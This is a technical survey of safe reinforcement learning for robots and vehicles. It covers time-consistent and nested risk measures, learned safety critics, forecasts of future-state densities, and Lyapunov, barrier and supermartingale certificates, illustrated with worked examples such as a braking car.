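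A risk measure is time consistent if this can't happen. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (2026) states the condition in terms of costs. If two plans cost the same now, and the first is no riskier than the second from the next step onward, then the first must also be no riskier when assessed now. CVaR of the total cost violates this condition. In a system that replans at every step, the violation also undermines the reported risk, because the initial estimate of 0.7 describes a plan that the system won't carry out.

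Failure probability does not have this problem, because the probability of failing from the start is the average of the probabilities of failing from each possible next state. The backward recursion works for the same reason.

One remedy for CVaR is to commit to the original plan. At B, the system would use α = 1 instead of 0.1, because the original calculation averaged over everything that could happen there. This preserves the meaning of the initial risk estimate, but requires the system to accept a gamble that looks unsafe once it reaches B.

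### Nested risk measures and their caution

The other remedy is to measure risk one step at a time. Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, developed a form of the backward recursion that replaces the average with a one-step risk measure ρ:

V_H(s) = c(s) + ρ(V_(H−1)(s'))

Here c(s) is the cost in the current state and V_H(s) is the risk over the next H steps. If ρ is the mean, the recursion gives the ordinary expected cost. If ρ is CVaR, the recursion takes the CVaR of the next step's CVaR, and so on to the end of the horizon. Under standard conditions, every time-consistent measure has this nested form. *Risk-Averse Approximate Dynamic Programming with Quantile-Based Risk Measures* (2015) notes that designers can also start by choosing the one-step measures and build a time-consistent measure from them.

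In Gagne and Dayan's example, the gamble at B has a nested CVaR of −2 and the safe choice has one of 0. The system therefore plans to make the safe choice at B and still makes it when it gets there.

Nesting can make a system extremely cautious. For example, the car with unreliable brakes at d = 100 and v = 4 has a real probability of hitting the wall far below one in a billion. At α = 0.1, however, the worst tenth of outcomes at each step is exactly the case in which the brakes fail. Nested CVaR averages over that case alone at every step, so it evaluates the car as if its brakes never worked. Over a horizon of 26 steps or more, it gives the car the maximum risk of 1.

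Gagne and Dayan found the same effect in a small simulated grid. The agent scored 3 for leaving on the right, lost 2 for leaving on the left, and lost 15 if it slipped off the bottom. Slips were twice as likely when it moved right as when it moved left. At α = 0.18, an agent that committed to its original plan kept heading right even from the bottom row. An agent that reapplied ordinary CVaR at every step started right but turned back after slipping down a row. An agent that used nested CVaR headed for the left exit from the start.

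Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian point out in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* that nested risk is not always higher than ordinary risk. Suppose that half of all runs cost 5, and that the other half have a 20% chance of costing 10 and otherwise cost nothing. Ordinary CVaR at α = 0.5 is the average cost of the worst half of all outcomes, which contains the runs that cost 10 and most of those that cost 5, so it is 6. Nested CVaR first computes the CVaR of each branch, 5 for the first and 4 for the second, and then takes the worse branch, which gives 5. Nested CVaR is therefore not a safe upper bound on ordinary CVaR.

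Nested CVaR is also hard to explain. Iancu and colleagues note that its value has no direct relation to the measure used at each step, so a nested CVaR of 5 doesn't mean that the worst half of outcomes averages 5. Designers can't fix this by choosing different one-step measures. According to Shapiro and Li, in the broad class of measures that includes CVaR, only the mean and the worst case can be written as a nesting of one-step measures from that class.

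*Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) points out that nested CVaR is unaffected by improvements outside the worst share of outcomes. A plan can therefore have the best possible score at the start and still contain a poor choice in some less dangerous branch, which the system would reject on reaching that branch. Choosing the best action separately in every state during the backward recursion avoids this.

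Failure probability over a stated horizon is the better main figure for a safety report, with ordinary CVaR as a second figure where failures differ in severity. Nested risk measures are better suited to choosing actions than to reporting how much risk a system carries.

### Safety critics

A walking robot has too many states to store the risk of each in a table, and simulating thousands of rollouts before every action takes too long. Researchers therefore train a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate the risk directly. Given a state s and an action a, the critic estimates Q(s, a), the discounted probability that the system will fail if it takes action a now and follows its current policy afterwards.

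Temporal-difference learning trains the critic on single transitions. For a transition from state s and action a to state s', the training target is

y = 1 if s' is a failure, and y = γQ(s', a') otherwise

where a' is an action drawn from the policy. Each update changes the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and y. This is the failure-probability recursion again, with a discount in place of a fixed number of steps. (Reachability methods use a similar recursion to carry the worst future margin backwards.) Information about failures spreads backwards in the same way. A recorded collision from (2, 4) first raises the car's estimated risk in that state, and only then can a transition from (6, 4) to (2, 4) raise the estimate at (6, 4).

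Critics tend to be optimistic because failures are rare. If one transition in a thousand ends in failure, a network that always predicts zero risk has a very small average error. Its training targets come from its own predictions, so they are too low as well. Using the critic to choose actions makes the problem worse because it favors actions whose risk the critic underestimates, just as planning with a learned model favors actions that benefit from the model's errors.

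Bharadhwaj and colleagues countered this by making the critic deliberately pessimistic. They added a term to the training loss:

β × (average Q over recorded actions − average Q over the policy's own actions)

Minimising this term raises the predicted risk for actions that the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions in the data. The two effects cancel where the policy's choices match the data, so the added pessimism, scaled by β, applies mainly to actions that are rare in the data.

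During training, the robot drew actions from its policy until it found one with a predicted risk below a threshold. If 100 draws produced none, it took the action with the lowest predicted risk. The threshold became stricter as the failure rate in the previous round of training approached the permitted limit.

In simulated tasks including navigating around traps, pushing a block with a robot arm and walking on four legs, this reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. Failures still occurred when the permitted rate was zero, because the critic can't predict failures until it has been trained on some. Bharadhwaj and colleagues also proved an upper bound on each new policy's failure probability, but one term in it is divided by (1 − γ)², which multiplies the term by 10,000 when γ = 0.99. The bound is therefore informative only if the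 policy changes very little at each update. The experiments are stronger evidence than the bound, but the critic's output is an intentional overestimate and can't be used as a measured failure rate.

### Predicting failure within half a second

A more recent design replaces the discount with an explicit horizon. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would get through the next H steps without a failure such as a fall. They labelled every recorded state by what happened over those steps and trained the critic as a classifier, so its targets come from outcomes in the simulator rather than from its own earlier predictions.

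The system counters optimism in several ways. It stores failures separately and draws 80% of each training batch from that store, so the critic keeps training on them after the policy has learned to avoid most of them. It gives less weight to failures further in the future because they are harder to attribute to the present state. Five separately trained networks make each prediction, and the system uses the CVaR of their predictions at α = 0.4, which is the average of the two most pessimistic. This CVaR accounts for disagreement between the networks, not for randomness in the environment.

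A classifier trained on batches filled with failures will generally overstate the probability of failure, because failures are far more common in the batches than in reality. That may be acceptable for triggering an intervention, but the output would need recalibrating before anyone could use it as a failure probability.

When the predicted safety falls too quickly, a safety filter changes the action by the smallest amount that should correct the decline. The filter allows larger violations, at a penalty, when the five networks disagree, so it is more permissive where the critic's predictions are least certain. The pessimistic average partly offsets this.

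Ju and colleagues tested horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps. They trained the critic on flat ground, then tested the robot on flat and uneven ground with pushes twice as strong as in training. In separate tests, they added random errors to the robot's actions. A horizon of 25 steps, or 0.5 seconds, gave the most consistent results. With a horizon of one step, the filter reacted too late and the robot failed more often under strong disturbances. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious, which reduced task performance and sometimes the share of successful runs. The best horizon for a learned critic can therefore be shorter than the period over which people care about risk. However, the paper's list of settings gives a horizon of 5, so it is unclear which value the other experiments used.

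One of those experiments compared the critic with SafeFall, an existing method for predicting falls in humanoid robots.

| Measure | Receding-horizon critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | Receding-horizon critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning before failure | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |
| Unsafe runs predicted safe | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| Safe runs predicted unsafe | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
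| Reported accuracy | 61.6% | 62.0% | 58.0% | 54.8% |

The new critic gave earlier warnings and missed fewer failures, but raised more false alarms. The warning times count only failures that the critic predicted. At least some of the other figures must also be misdescribed, because they are incompatible. A critic that misclassifies 8.0% of unsafe runs and 7.4% of safe ones would be at least 92% accurate. The comparison supports the claim of earlier warning better than any claim about overall accuracy.

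The paper also compares two ways of predicting how an action would affect safety. The first uses the simulator's standard dynamics to predict the next state and then applies the critic to that state. The second gives the action directly to the critic. On uneven ground with strong pushes, the standard dynamics no longer matched the robot's actual motion. In one run, the first version predicted that safety would drop to about 0.5 while the true next state scored close to 1, and the filter made unnecessary corrections. The second version was more robust to pushes, but the first did better when errors in the robot's actions were frequent. All of these tests were in simulation.

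## Forecasting the density of future states

A safety critic estimates the risk of one kind of failure, and it may need retraining when an obstacle moves. Forecasting the full distribution of future states avoids this retraining. The probability of being in a failure state at a given time is the probability mass inside the failure set, and the same forecast works for any other failure set.

Suppose the braking car has speed 4 and brakes fully, but a poor sensor leaves its distance from the wall uncertain, anywhere from 4 to 14 with equal probability. The density is 0.1 per unit of distance. Braking moves the whole distribution towards the wall by 3, then 2, then 1. After one step it covers 1 to 11. After two steps it covers −1 to 9, with 10% below zero, and after three it covers −2 to 8, with 20% below zero. The dynamics contain no randomness, so all of this risk comes from the uncertain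 start.

In this example, a car that has hit the wall stays below zero, so the mass in the failure set at the last step equals the probability of ever failing. But a simulated drone may fly into a pole and out the other side, leaving the failure set. The largest mass in the failure set at any single time is then only a lower bound on the probability of failing during the run, and the sum over all times (the union bound) is an upper bound. Freezing each trajectory at its first failure makes the final mass in the failure set equal to the probability of failure.

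The density of future states depends on the policy and the starting distribution, while the density of the training data depends on who collected the data and how they drove. A new policy can therefore give a high future density to speeds that never appear in the data.

### How a density changes as states move

Take a small region around a state x, with density p(x). One step of the dynamics under a fixed policy, x' = F(x), moves the region and stretches or squeezes it. Its volume changes by the factor |det J(x)|, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each component of F with respect to each component of x. The region's mass stays the same, so its density changes by the inverse factor:

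p'(x') = p(x) / |det J(x)|

If several states lead to the same x', their contributions add up. In the braking example, each step subtracts a constant from the distance, so the factor is 1 and the density stays at 0.1.

In continuous time the dynamics give a velocity, dx/dt = f(x). Over a short time h the state moves to about x + h f(x), and the determinant is about 1 + h ∇·f(x). Here ∇·f is the divergence, the sum of the derivatives of each component of f with respect to its own coordinate. It is positive where trajectories spread apart and negative where they converge. Dividing the density by this factor and letting h shrink to zero gives the rate of change along a trajectory:

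d(log p)/dt = −∇·f(x)

At a fixed location, the density also changes because trajectories carry mass in and out. The Liouville equation accounts for both effects, in the same way that fluid mechanics accounts for the conservation of mass:

∂p/∂t + ∇·(p f) = 0

Suppose that dx/dt = −x and that x starts uniformly distributed on [−1, 1], with density 0.5. The divergence is −1 everywhere, so the log density rises by 1 per unit of time. After one unit, the interval has shrunk to [−0.368, 0.368] and the density is 0.5e, or about 1.36. The total probability is still 1, since the interval's width is 0.736 and 0.736 × 1.36 is 1. If the system fails when x is above 0.3 at that time, the failure probability is (0.368 − 0.3) × 1.36, or 9.2%.

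### Learning the density from trajectories

Following one trajectory gives the density at only one point. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Density Distribution of Reachable States for Autonomous Systems*, trained a neural network to supply it everywhere. They used the fact that the density at the end of a trajectory is the starting density multiplied by a factor

G(x₀, t) = exp(−∫ ∇·f dτ)

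where the integral runs along the trajectory from time 0 to t. In the shrinking example G is e^t. Because G does not depend on the starting distribution, engineers can change that distribution later without retraining the network.

The network takes a starting state and a time, and predicts G and the state at that time. The training loss penalises errors in the predicted state and violations of the Liouville equation, so training requires no measured densities. When a simulator's equations are hidden, Meng and colleagues estimate the divergence by nudging each state variable and measuring how the velocity changes.

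They tested this on ten simulated systems with 2 to 16 dimensions, including an F-16's ground-collision avoidance and a platoon of eight cars, using 10,000 trajectories for each. They measured error by the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and computed the reference densities by solving the equations along trajectories. On systems with seven or more dimensions, the network's error was 30% to 99.9% lower than that of kernel density estimation, a standard method that places a small bump of probability on each sampled state.

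Meng and colleagues turned densities into probabilities by using the network's piecewise linear units. Because of these units, an existing tool can divide the starting states into polyhedral cells within which the whole network is linear. The network maps each cell to another polyhedron of future states, with a lowest and a highest density. Multiplying these two densities by the volume of the polyhedron that overlaps the failure set, then adding up the results for all cells, gives a range for the probability of failure. Together, the polyhedra of future states form the reachable set, which contains every state the network predicts the system could reach.

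For a ground robot passing an obstacle, the estimated collision probability fell from 4.2% to about 3.5 in a million as uncertainty about its starting state decreased. A worst-case analysis would have shown that a collision was possible but not how likely it was. In several systems, more than 90% of the probability lay in less than 10% of the volume spanned by the simulated states, so the size of a reachable set can be a poor guide to risk.

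The division into cells failed numerically on six of the ten systems. The resulting probability range describes the learned network, so if the network has errors, the real system's probability can fall outside the range. Even for the network, the range is approximate, because the calculation uses the starting density at the centre of each cell. The comparison of average densities is too coarse to support a risk estimate of a few parts per million.

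*Case Studies for Computing Density of Reachable States for Safe Autonomous Motion* (Meng, Qiu, et al., 2022), a follow-up, replaced the cells with samples. The network predicts where sampled starting states will end up and the density at those points, and the method interpolates between them. A planner adds up the collision probability over all time steps and obstacles, and changes a planned segment if the sum exceeds 0.01%. In simulated driving and hovercraft tests, the density estimates were about as accurate as those from simple simulation with 100 times as many samples. Among planners with a safety rate above 99%, this one reached its goal most often. That result supports the method at a risk of around 1%, but doesn't show that the planner can enforce its 0.01% limit.

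### Random disturbances

The Liouville equation assumes that the current state determines the next one. Random disturbances such as gusts add a term that spreads the density out, which gives the Fokker-Planck equation. Kong, Laurenti and colleagues (2024), in *Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Networks in Fokker-Planck PDEs*, trained one network to satisfy this equation for known dynamics and a second to estimate the first one's error. If the second network is accurate enough, the true error at any given time is at most twice the largest error it estimates for that time. In the experiments the bound held and averaged between 5% and 21% of the density's peak. Only linear systems were tested in up to ten dimensions; the nonlinear ones had one or two, because computing a reference density for large nonlinear systems was impractical.

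If the dynamics are unknown, someone has to run the real system to learn the density, and those runs can fail. In *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics*, Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli (2025) start from a control setting already known to be safe. They run the system repeatedly with that setting, estimate the density of the resulting states, and integrate it over the safe region to estimate the probability that the system is safe. A regression extends these estimates to other settings and times. They next try the setting with the most uncertain prediction, among those for which a pessimistic estimate of safety exceeds a threshold. The system must also be likely to end where engineers can reset it.

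Brogat-Motte and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every setting tried meets the threshold if the density varies smoothly and the designer knows a limit on how irregular the safety function can be. The guarantee requires many runs. In their example of a very smooth system, halving the uncertainty at which exploration stops can multiply the number of settings by 8 and the required runs per setting by 512.

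Their experiment on a simulated vehicle moving in a plane also shows that a cautious learner finds out little about actions it hasn't tried. Over 1,000 control settings, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probability was 0.70 when each trial had to be at least 90% safe, and 0.002 with no safety requirement. An error of 0.70 is very large for a number between 0 and 1. Predictions from this kind of regression tend towards zero far from its data, so the model probably rated many safe but untried settings as unsafe.

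The paper defines safety up to time T as the lowest probability of being safe at any one time, which can greatly understate the risk of a whole run. Under this definition, the earlier fleet would count as 99.9% safe, even though each of its cars fails once per 1,000-step run. The sum that Meng, Qiu and colleagues use errs by overstating the risk.

### Tails, dimensions and changed policies

Failures usually lie in the tail of the distribution, where errors have little effect on average measures of accuracy. Suppose the true failure probability is 0.1% and a forecast gives 0.01%, but the forecast is correct about how states are distributed within the failure set and outside it. The forecast understates the risk tenfold, yet the KL divergence between the true distribution and the forecast is only about 0.0014.

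A bound on the largest density error can be just as uninformative. For a standard bell curve, a bound of 5% of the peak allows errors of up to about 0.02. If the failure set runs from 3 to 5, its true probability is 0.13%, but errors of that size across the range could add 4 percentage points. Kong and colleagues' bound would need to be far tighter in the tail to certify a small risk there.

Long horizons add another source of error. G depends on the derivatives of the dynamics, and a model can predict states well while getting those derivatives wrong. If the learned divergence is off by 0.1 throughout a run of 50 time units, the final density is off by a factor of e^5, or about 148.

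High dimension makes it hard even to find all the places where the system might go. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, proved that locating the reachable set to within a distance r takes a number of independent samples that grows, in the worst case, as

(e^(LT)/r)^n

where n is the number of dimensions, T the horizon, and L a limit on how fast neighbouring trajectories can separate. In ten dimensions, halving r multiplies the requirement by 1,024, and lengthening the horizon by 1/L multiplies it by about 22,000. An estimate can also cover 99.9% of the probability and still miss a distant region entirely. Choosing samples adaptively to seek out extreme states made the estimates more efficient in experiments with a simulated robot arm, but accuracy still deteriorated as the dimension grew.

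Counting failed rollouts avoids this problem because the standard error of a proportion depends on the number of runs, not the dimension. Counting is therefore the better method when engineers need one failure probability for one policy. A learned density is more useful when the starting distribution or the obstacles keep changing and there is no time for new simulations.

Changing the policy invalidates the forecast, because f includes the policy's response to each state. If a weaker controller makes x shrink at half the previous rate, the mass above 0.3 after one time unit rises from 9.2% to 25.3%. A safety filter that overrides some actions also changes the density, so the forecast must include it. Meng, Qiu and colleagues give the network the planned commands as extra inputs, and Brogat-Motte and colleagues do the same with control settings, but both methods then need data for similar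 commands or settings.

Other researchers choose the policy to shape the density. *Notes on Generative Modeling for Feedback Control and Planning* (2026) describes how to adjust a controller until the distribution of final states matches a target. *SplineFlow* (2026) adapts flow matching, a generative modelling technique, to dynamical systems. Flow matching trains a network to give velocities that carry one distribution into another, and the density obeys the Liouville equation as it changes.

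### Rantzer's condition and "almost all" trajectories

A density can also answer a question about the infinite future without a forecast for each time. Lyapunov's theorem, the standard tool for proving that a system settles at a resting state, uses a function that falls along every trajectory. Rantzer (2001), in *A dual to Lyapunov's stability theorem*, introduced a counterpart based on a density. Put the resting state at the origin. Suppose there is a non-negative function ρ, smooth everywhere except perhaps at the origin, whose total mass at distances greater than 1 is finite. If, in addition,

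∇·(ρf) > 0

at almost every state, then under mild conditions on f almost every trajectory tends to the origin.

In *On Convexity in Stabilization of Nonlinear Systems*, Rantzer and Parrilo (2000) interpret ρ as the steady density of a substance that is produced at every point and moves with the flow. The amount away from the origin stays finite and constant even though more is always being produced, so the excess must flow into the origin. If the trajectories from some region of positive volume never went there, the substance from that region would accumulate elsewhere. For dx/dt = −x, the function ρ = 1/x² works because ρf = −1/x has the positive derivative 1/x².

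This condition has a practical advantage over Lyapunov's when engineers are also designing the controller u. If u enters the dynamics linearly, the condition is linear in ρ and the product ρu, so a mixture of two solutions is also a solution. Optimisation software can therefore search for the controller and the proof together. *Dual Lyapunov-based Synchronization Control of Rössler System* (2026) applies the theorem to synchronising a chaotic system. *On the Almost Global Stability of Invariant Sets* (Karabacak, Wisniewski and Leth, 2016) proves a version for systems that move in discrete steps. *A converse theorem for density functions* (Rantzer, 2002) proves the converse, that a suitable density exists whenever almost all trajectories converge.

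"Almost all" means that the exceptional starting states have zero volume. A randomly drawn starting state has zero probability of being one of them, but engineers often choose the starting state deliberately, such as a pendulum balanced exactly upright. Convergence also does not restrict the path a trajectory takes. *Almost Global Stochastic Stability*, which extends the theorem to random systems, notes that a trajectory starting close to the origin may move very far away before it converges.

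Both gaps appear in a system with two state variables:

dx/dt = −2x + x² − y²
dy/dt = −6y + 2xy

With ρ = 1/(x² + y²)², the divergence of ρf is 16y²/(x² + y²)³, which is positive except on the line y = 0, so Rantzer's theorem applies. But from any start with y = 0 and x above 2, the state runs off to infinity. From x = 3 and y = 0.001, the state returns to the origin, but only after travelling about 27,000 units away. The theorem doesn't limit how far the state can travel before it returns, so a system can satisfy the theorem's conditions even if many of its trajectories pass through the failure set.

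## Lyapunov and barrier functions as certificates

Rantzer's condition shows where almost every trajectory ends, but trajectories can still cross the failure set on the way. Lyapunov and barrier functions restrict the whole path. Each assigns a number to every state, and the designer checks how that number can change in one step. If the check succeeds everywhere in a suitable set of states, it proves a claim about all future steps without a long simulation.

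### Functions that fall at every step

A Lyapunov function W is zero at a goal state, positive everywhere else, and lower after each step until the system reaches the goal. Suppose the state is a single number x, the next state is x³, the goal is 0, and W = x². From x = 0.5 the next state is 0.125, and W falls from 0.25 to about 0.016. From x = 2 the next state is 8, and W rises from 4 to 64. W falls only when x lies between −1 and 1, so it can't prove anything about starting states outside that range.

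*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses a standard theorem about level sets, each of which contains all states where W is at most some number ℓ. If the dynamics are Lipschitz continuous and W falls at every state of a level set except the goal, then every trajectory that starts in the set never leaves it and converges to the goal.

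The proof that trajectories stay inside the set is by induction. If the state at step t is in the set, then W(s_t) ≤ ℓ and the one-step condition applies, so W(s_(t+1)) ≤ W(s_t) ≤ ℓ and the next state is in the set too. Since the starting state is in the set, so is every later one. Convergence follows because W keeps falling and can't level off at a positive value. If it did, the state would remain in a region where each step lowers W by at least some fixed amount, and W would eventually become negative, which is impossible. In the example, the level set with ℓ = 0.9 meets the condition and the one with ℓ = 4 does not.

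Finding W is usually harder than using it. Total energy is a common candidate for mechanical systems. Berkenkamp and colleagues also use the total future cost under a policy, which works if every state except the goal has a positive cost. Each step lowers this total by exactly the cost of that step.

A control Lyapunov function requires only that, in each state, at least one available action makes W fall. The policy then has to choose such an action.

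A Lyapunov function can prove convergence without proving safety. The braking car's speed is a Lyapunov function for stopping, because it falls by 1 at each braking step and is zero once the car has stopped. But this is true whether the car stops before the wall or beyond it. To prove safety with a Lyapunov function, the designer needs a level set that contains no failure state.

### Barrier functions and the braking car

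A barrier function shows that a system avoids failure states, but not that it reaches a goal. In *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) require such a function B to be zero or more in every permitted starting state and negative in every failure state. The system must also never move from a state with B ≥ 0 to one with B < 0. The same induction then shows that no trajectory from a permitted start ever fails. A control barrier function only requires that some available action keep B at zero or more, which makes the set of states with B ≥ 0 control-invariant.

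The car's safety margin d is not a control barrier function. At d = 0 and v = 2 the margin is still acceptable, but even full braking leads to d = −1. The spare distance works:

B = d − v(v − 1)/2

B can only be zero or more if d is too, so no failure state has B ≥ 0. If a moving car brakes, its speed becomes v − 1 and its distance d − (v − 1), so the new value is

B' = d − (v − 1) − (v − 1)(v − 2)/2 = d − v(v − 1)/2 = B

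Braking leaves B unchanged, and so does staying put once the car has stopped. Every state with B ≥ 0 therefore has an action that keeps B ≥ 0. Holding the speed lowers B by v, and accelerating lowers it by 2v + 1. A safety filter can use these decreases directly. At d = 10 and v = 3, B is 7 and accelerating would lower it to 0, so the filter can allow it once before the car has to brake.

Designers often want the system to slow down before it reaches the boundary, so they require B' ≥ κB for some κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, the car at B = 7 must keep at least 3.5. The filter now forbids accelerating, which would leave 0, but allows holding the speed, which would leave 4. With κ = 0 the system can use all its spare distance in one step, and with κ = 1 it can never use any.

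In continuous time, the corresponding condition limits how fast B can fall. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, write it as dB/dt + α(B) ≥ 0, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B can fall quickly while it is large but not at all when it reaches zero. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, this condition is linear in the action. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) find the permitted action closest to the task policy's choice by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that can be solved quickly enough for use during operation.

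The formula for the car's B came from its known stopping distance. For systems with polynomial dynamics, sum-of-squares programming can search for a polynomial barrier and its proof together. Reachability methods can compute the largest safe set if the state has few enough dimensions. For most other systems, researchers now train a neural network to represent B.

### Bounding the probability of failure

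If chance affects the dynamics, there may be no set that the system is certain to stay in. A barrier can still limit the probability of failure. Take a function M that is never negative, is at least 1 in every failure state, and does not rise on average from any state that isn't a failure:

E[M(s')] ≤ M(s)

The resulting sequence of values is a supermartingale. The probability of ever failing from a state s_0 is then at most M(s_0). If we freeze each run at its first failure, the average of M over all runs after H steps is at most M(s_0), because no step raises the average. M is at least 1 for failed runs and at least 0 for the others, so the average is at least the share of runs that have failed. That share is therefore at most M(s_0), however large H is.

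The exact probability of ever failing meets this condition with equality, and every other valid M is at least as large. Computing the exact probability requires the full backward recursion, whereas a looser M can be a simple formula. For the car whose brakes work with probability 0.9, one such formula is

M = g(v)/1.5^B

with g equal to 0.67, 0.71, 0.83, 1.13 and 2.06 at speeds 0 to 4. When the brakes work, B stays the same and the lower speed reduces g. When they fail, B drops by v and M rises. With these values of g, the first effect at least offsets the second on average. At d = 20 and v = 4 the formula gives a bound of 0.7%, while the true risk is about 0.03%. At d = 10 the bound is 41% and the true risk 5.4%. At d = 6 the bound exceeds 1 and is useless.

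Sometimes M can rise by up to c per step on average. After H steps its average is at most M(s_0) + cH, so the probability of failing within H steps is at most

M(s_0) + cH

If M starts at 0.05 and c = 0.0001, the bound over 1,000 steps is 0.05 + 0.0001 × 1,000, or 15%. The bound reaches 100% at 9,500 steps, so it no longer limits the risk over an infinite horizon.

An error in a learned model can produce this kind of rise. Suppose M lies between 0 and 1 and does not rise on average in the model. If the model's probability for any set of next states is wrong by at most 0.0001, the true average of M at the next step can exceed the model's average by at most 0.0001. Over 1,000 steps, this can raise a 5% bound to 15%.

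Neural networks can represent functions of this kind. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) trains a network to approximate the solution of an equation that describes where a random system settles. The dReal solver then checks that the learned function satisfies a stochastic Lyapunov condition by searching for violations or proving there are none. The verified set of starting states from which the system probably settles was larger than the one found with sum-of-squares programming. Systems with many dimensions remained difficult because generating the training data and verifying the result both require much more computation.

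*VeRecycle* (2025) defines a reach-avoid certificate as a non-negative function that proves a policy has at least a stated probability of reaching its target without entering an unsafe state. The system tends to move towards states where the function is low.

### A planner with a learned barrier

Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, combined a barrier with planning in a learned model. Their robot begins without knowing its dynamics or where the unsafe states are. A range sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, and the system trains a barrier h on those labels and several probabilistic networks on its recorded transitions. The planner rejects an action sequence if any simulated rollout violates a cautious version of the condition

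E[h(s')] ≥ κh(s)

with κ = 0.95. The cautious version applies h to the predicted average next state and then subtracts an allowance for the predicted spread.

This condition alone doesn't give a failure probability, because a rare large drop could take h below zero while its average stays high. An earlier theorem therefore also uses the variance of h and the largest amount by which h can fall below its average in one step. Because h always lies between −1 and 1, that largest drop is at most 2. But with noise as small as in these experiments, a drop of 2 is wildly pessimistic. Kaypak and colleagues replaced it with a smaller cutoff D and added the probability that some step exceeds the cutoff. The chance of leaving the safe set within H steps is then at most

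T(κ^H h(s_0)/D, σ√S/D) + H × (probability of a drop larger than D)

where T(λ, ξ) = (ξ²/(λ + ξ²))^(λ + ξ²) e^λ. Here σ² is a limit on the variance of h after one step, and S adds up the effect of that variance over the horizon, with less weight on earlier steps.

For the paper's simulated car at a state where h = 0.1, the bound over 25 steps is about 91% in the version with a maximum drop of 2 and about 0.1% in the new version. Over 50 steps the new bound rises to about 37%, mainly because κ^H falls from 0.28 to 0.08. Kaypak and colleagues report the same pattern along one circular drive. The older bound stayed close to 1 throughout. The new one was close to 0 over a 25-step horizon, but over 40- and 50-step horizons it rose when the car came near an unsafe region.

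Fifty steps last only one second in this simulation, and a full circular drive lasts 1,000 steps. The calculation also used the true noise distribution, which an engineer with a real robot would have to estimate. The planner had no safety violations in 1,000 evaluation episodes on each of six tasks, so its actual risk was probably far below the bounds at longer horizons.

None of the four methods the paper compares it with was this safe on every task. The closest alternative used similar learned dynamics but replaced the barrier with a large penalty for predicted states that a classifier labelled unsafe. It was safe in every episode on five tasks, but in only 89.5% of episodes when the car had to drive in a circle. The barrier planner's caution meant it earned less reward than this alternative on all three circular-driving tasks.

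### Enforcing a limit on expected cost

Lyapunov functions can also enforce a limit on cumulative cost. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) considers a policy that must perform a task while keeping the expected total of a separate safety cost below a limit. A common approach adds a penalty for exceeding the limit and adjusts the size of the penalty during training. The resulting policy satisfies the limit once training converges, but there is little guarantee that the policies used before then will satisfy it.

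Chow and colleagues look for a non-negative function W that falls on average by at least the cost of each step:

E[W(s')] ≤ W(s) − cost(s)

W must be zero when the run ends and no higher than the cost limit in the starting state. Summing the inequality over a run shows that the expected total cost is at most W(s_0), since W can't fall below zero. If failure costs 1 and ends the run, the probability of failure is also at most W(s_0). The inequality is linear in the probabilities that the policy gives to each action, so a learning algorithm can enforce it separately in every state.

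The method needs a baseline policy that already satisfies the limit. The baseline's expected future cost is a valid W, but it leaves the new policy little freedom, so Chow and colleagues add an allowance to each step. Suppose the limit is 0.10, the baseline has an expected cost of 0.04, and its runs last 30 steps on average. Spreading the unused 0.06 evenly gives 0.002 per step. In each state, the new policy can then choose actions that make the average next value of W up to 0.002 higher than under the baseline.

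Any policy that meets the condition stays within the limit, but the best such policy may be worse than the best policy overall. Chow and colleagues prove that a suitable W permits an optimal policy if the baseline is close enough to one. This is hard to check because it requires estimating the baseline's distance from an unknown optimal policy. On a two-dimensional planning task, their algorithms balanced safety and performance better than earlier methods. The algorithms did not extend easily to continuous actions such as motor torques, a problem that *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) later addressed.

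The guarantee applies when W satisfies the inequality exactly. In a large problem, the system has to learn W from data. If the learned W is too low in states that lead to high costs, the policy can exceed the limit while passing every one-step check. A small excess at each step also adds up over the run, as c does in the probability bound.

### Requiring decrease for every plausible model

A proof about a real system with unknown dynamics requires a bound on the model's error. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a Gaussian process with mean prediction μ(s, a) and spread σ(s, a). They assume a known β such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true next state lies within βσ(s, a) of μ(s, a) for every state and action at once. This probability therefore applies to the whole run and does not shrink as the horizon grows. A separate 95% band for each step would give a much weaker guarantee, because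 the true state would probably fall outside the band many times over 1,000 steps.

Suppose that W differs between any two states by at most L_W times the distance between them. Then W is at most W(μ) + L_W βσ after the next step. If this bound is below W(s), W decreases under every model in the band, including the true one.

A computer can't test every point of a continuous space, so Berkenkamp and colleagues test a grid and demand a slightly larger fall:

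W(μ(s, a)) + L_W βσ(s, a) < W(s) − L_Δ τ

Here τ is the largest distance from any state to its nearest grid point, and L_Δ limits how much the change in W can vary between neighbouring states. The extra fall at each grid point guarantees that W also falls at the states around it.

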